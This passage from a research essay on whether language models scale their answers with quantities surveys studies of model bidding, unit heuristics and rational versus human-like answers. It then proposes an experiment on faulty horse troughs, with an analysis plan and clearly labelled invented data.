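The two answers contradict each other, although the change between them looks like a shift from caution to calculation. However the coin lands, the original game pays at least as much as the shortened one, so nobody should bid more for the shortened one. The median bid for the original game was $10, and nearly every model bid $21 for the shortened one, so at least ten models must have made this mistake. It is the same kind of error as valuing a whole region at less than the watershed inside it.

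In another version, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half of the models bid $100 a game, the most they could afford. Someone who cared only about the average prize would make that bid, but so would a model that just divided 10,000 by 100. It is a very bad bid, because a player would almost certainly need at least one prize of $8,192 or more to get the money back, and the chance of that in 100 games is 2.4 per cent.

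The models seem to use the result of a calculation when it gives them a usable number, and to fall back on a customary small sum when it doesn't. This would also explain why 23 of the 28 still named a finite sum they would pay after the prompt made them work out the original game's average prize, which is infinite. The median was again $10 or $20.

Numbers stated in the prompt also had more effect than numbers the models had to infer. When the prompt gave the player either $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models bid the full amount in at least one case, or named an infinite sum. When it gave the player's occupation instead (a crop sorter, a nurse or a manager of computer systems), 22 to 24 models did not raise their bids in line with income. This isn't necessarily a failure, because income should hardly matter to a bid of $10. But the difference suggests that a scope test should sometimes leave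 the amount for the model to infer.

The study may overstate how much the models calculate, for two reasons. Huang and colleagues left out models that could not work out the game's average prize, so all 28 remaining models could. Most models also had to answer immediately with a bare number, so some may have recalled the value of the shortened game, a standard exercise, instead of computing it.

Models can also respond to the digits in a prompt without combining them with the unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models whether, for example, 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. For Qwen3-4B, two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) explained 82 per cent of the variation in the model's preference, while the true difference in length explained 69 per cent. When the two lengths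 were close, the cues explained 76 per cent and the true difference 2 per cent. A response to "120 hectares" could therefore be partly a response to "120". Writing the same area as 1.2 square kilometres would show whether it is.

### Preferences and beliefs

If models calculate where they can and follow custom where they can't, they should do better on questions with a correct answer than on questions of taste. Bini and colleagues found this contrast in models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked each model sixteen classic questions, 100 times each. Six concerned preferences, such as choosing between $500 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000. The other ten concerned beliefs and included the Linda problem. The researchers called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and the rules of probability, and human-like if it matched the usual human error.

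| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers, out of 6 | Belief questions with mostly rational answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer models gave rational answers to belief questions 41 percentage points more often than older ones, but to preference questions 23 points less often. Larger models likewise gave rational answers to belief questions 24 points more often than smaller ones, and to preference questions 33 points less often. Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback makes preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve beliefs.

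For these four models, all 100 answers fell into the same category in 52 of the 64 model-question pairs. Repeating the questions therefore added little evidence, and the contrast depends on only six questions of one kind and ten of the other.

Memorisation could also produce the contrast. Textbooks explain the correct answer to the Linda problem, but when they discuss a choice between gambles, they report what most people prefer and may well defend that preference. A model that had memorised both discussions would seem rational about beliefs and human about preferences without reasoning about either.

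One of the study's other tasks is harder to explain in this way, because it used newly simulated data. Each value in a series was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value almost as well as someone who knew ρ, while smaller models' forecasts kept too much of the last value, as people's do. The large models seemed to make this error too when forecasting five steps ahead, which would mean that they adjusted too little for the longer horizon. But the measure used there magnifies small errors. If ρ is 0.2, only 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, of the current value should remain after five steps. A forecast that keeps 1 per cent of it is nearly perfect, yet it implies a ρ of 0.40.

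If current models show the same contrast, a single model could give proportional estimates of probabilities and quantities but flat estimates of prices and ratings. To test this, researchers would have to ask the model for all four about the same case.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody has yet run the experiment proposed below. One scenario could involve heated drinking troughs whose faulty wiring gives horses electric shocks. Horses, electricians and wiring are all familiar, but a model is unlikely to have read a survey that combines them. A typical prompt states how many troughs are faulty and asks one of four questions. Every prompt is separate, so the model never sees another amount or its own earlier answers.

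| Measure | What the model estimates | Correct elasticity, troughs wired separately | Correct elasticity, troughs on one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The most that an animal charity should pay to make all the troughs safe | Close to 1 if every horse counts equally | Close to 1 if every horse counts equally |
| Rating | How serious the problem is, on a scale with no upper limit | Above 0 | Above 0 |
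| Probability | The chance that the wiring starts at least one fire next week | 1, after a conversion | 0 |
| Factual quantity | How many days an electrician needs to make all the troughs safe | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the most important check for a learned rule. In this version, all the troughs are on one circuit, a single switch makes them safe, and a fire can start only in the shared transformer. Adding troughs then increases the number of injured horses but not the work or the risk of fire. A model that follows the rule "scale with the number" will still raise all four answers.

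The probability needs converting because it can't exceed 1. If each trough independently has a chance p of starting a fire, the chance P of at least one fire among q troughs satisfies

$$-\ln(1-P) = q \times \left(-\ln(1-p)\right)$$

so the left-hand side should double when the number of troughs doubles, whatever p the model assumes. Uncertainty about p pulls the correct elasticity slightly below 1, but hardly at all when P is small, which is why the question covers only one week.

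The number of troughs runs from about 100 to 100,000 and includes less round figures such as 3,870. Some amounts should be larger than any likely to appear in this context in a model's training data, because a learned procedure can fail outside its usual range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small model trained on addition. Its activations clearly encoded the last digits of both numbers, but its accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits.

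A third of the prompts give the amount in digits and a third in words. The rest only imply it, for example as one trough for every seat in a large football stadium. In separate prompts, the model estimates how many troughs that would be, and the analysis uses this estimate as the amount. This keeps a wrong guess about stadium size from being mistaken for insensitivity to scope.

Half the prompts describe the injuries calmly, and half describe a thirsty foal that trembles at the trough and is afraid to drink. Both versions state the same injury and recovery time, so only the emotional intensity differs. The two versions must also be the same length, because a longer description alone can raise a model's valuation, as Reusens and colleagues found with hotel rooms.

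The prompt gives the charity an annual budget of either $2 billion or $4 billion, to test whether the model simply recommends a fixed share of the budget. A model that does so would double its answer when the budget doubles, although both budgets are so large that the difference should barely change the price. Each prompt also contains an irrelevant number that varies, such as the length of the inspector's report. Pairing each value of this number with each amount, as in the anchoring experiment with birds, shows whether the number raises or lowers the answers overall or makes them less sensitive to the amount.

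Finally, the models answer half the prompts immediately and half after written reasoning. Four measures, four amounts, two levels of intensity, three ways of stating the amount, two kinds of wiring and two reasoning conditions make 384 prompts per scenario. Thirty scenarios would need 11,520 prompts. Since a model often gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt, adding scenarios is more informative than rerunning the same prompts.

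### Analysing the answers

For each measure and condition, researchers would fit

$$\ln(\text{answer}) = a_s + \varepsilon \ln q + b\,V + c\,(V \times \ln q)$$

where $a_s$ is a separate starting level for each scenario, ε is the scope elasticity, and V is 1 for a vivid description and 0 for a calm one. If ln q is measured from its average, b is the effect of vividness at a middling amount. For prices, c helps to tell multiplying from adding. If a vivid description makes each horse count for more, it raises the price by the same percentage at every amount and c is zero. If emotion and number are separate reasons that the model adds together, vividness matters proportionally less as the number grows, and c is negative. Answers of zero have no logarithm, so their frequency needs reporting separately.

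The next table shows invented answers about the electrician's working days from three imaginary models. Each cell gives the answer for 100 troughs and then for 10,000.

| Condition (invented data) | Scope tracker | Attitude expresser | Rule follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate wiring, calm description | 50; 5,000 | 200; 317 | 50; 5,000 |
| Separate wiring, vivid description | 50; 5,000 | 400; 634 | 50; 5,000 |
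| One circuit, calm description | 1; 1 | 200; 317 | 50; 5,000 |
| Separate wiring, calm description, amount only implied | 50; 5,000 | 200; 317 | 500; 500 |

The attitude expresser has an elasticity of 0.10 throughout, and it doubles its estimate when the foal trembles, even though the trembling doesn't affect the electrician's work. The scope tracker and the rule follower both have an elasticity of 1 in the first two rows, so an ordinary scope test could not distinguish them. On a single circuit, the tracker's elasticity drops to 0 while the rule follower's stays at 1. When the prompt contains no figure for the amount, the rule follower has nothing to multiply and gives a stock answer. A rule follower that first converted the stadium into a number would pass this test but still fail the single-circuit one.

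A further analysis checks whether one shared factor explains all four measures, as the attitude account predicts. Suppose a single attitude depends on the amount with weight α and on vividness with weight β, and each measure m stretches it by its own amount λₘ. Then

$$\varepsilon_m = \lambda_m\,\alpha, \qquad b_m = \lambda_m\,\beta, \qquad \frac{b_m}{\varepsilon_m} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

and the ratio on the right is the same for every measure. For the invented attitude expresser, a vivid description doubles the answer, and so would multiplying the troughs by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If one attitude lies behind everything, vividness should be worth a thousandfold increase for prices, ratings, probabilities and working days alike.

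A scope tracker does not fit this pattern, because vividness may reasonably affect its prices and ratings but not its probabilities or working days. But the rule follower fits a single factor perfectly, because its b is zero for every measure and the factor is the number in the prompt. A shared factor therefore supports the attitude account only if vividness contributes to it, including on the two factual questions.

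The adding-up test uses separate prompts for 4,000 troughs in the north of a province, 6,000 in the south and all 10,000. The tracker and the rule follower answer 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 days, which add up. The attitude expresser answers 289, 301 and 317, so its parts sum to 1.86 times the whole. A constant elasticity already implies such an excess, so the excess is not independent evidence. For any model with constant elasticity ε, the answers for two equal halves sum to 2^(1−ε) times the answer for the whole. The test adds evidence when the ratio differs from this prediction, for example because the model has a threshold between 6,000 and 10,000. For prices, the question about the south should state that the troughs in the north are already safe. Probabilities need the same conversion as before.

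### What the experiment could not settle

A model could follow a richer rule, such as "multiply by the number unless the parts are connected", and pass every condition. Researchers could add more conditions, but on the cases tested, a model with enough rules would always match one that weighs the amount. At some point the distinction stops mattering to someone who only wants good answers to similar questions, but it still matters for unfamiliar questions, where the rules may fail without warning.

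The answers alone would also not show how the model produced them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes this point about models that reproduce human patterns, since the process behind the answers may be nothing like the human one. The model's written reasoning may not show the process either, because models' explanations can leave out features of the prompt that systematically affect their answers. Researchers could test the process by changing the model's internal representation of the number of troughs and seeing which of the four answers changed. That would require an open model, which rules out the strongest ones.

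For prices and ratings, an elasticity between 0 and 1 would remain ambiguous, because the design doesn't establish whether each additional safe trough should be worth less than the last, or by how much. The factual questions don't have this problem, but even if a model answers them well, its prices may still express an attitude.

The experiment also could not show where a flat answer came from. The model might have learned it from published surveys, from how people write about suffering animals, or from later training that rewards moderate-sounding amounts. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each one.
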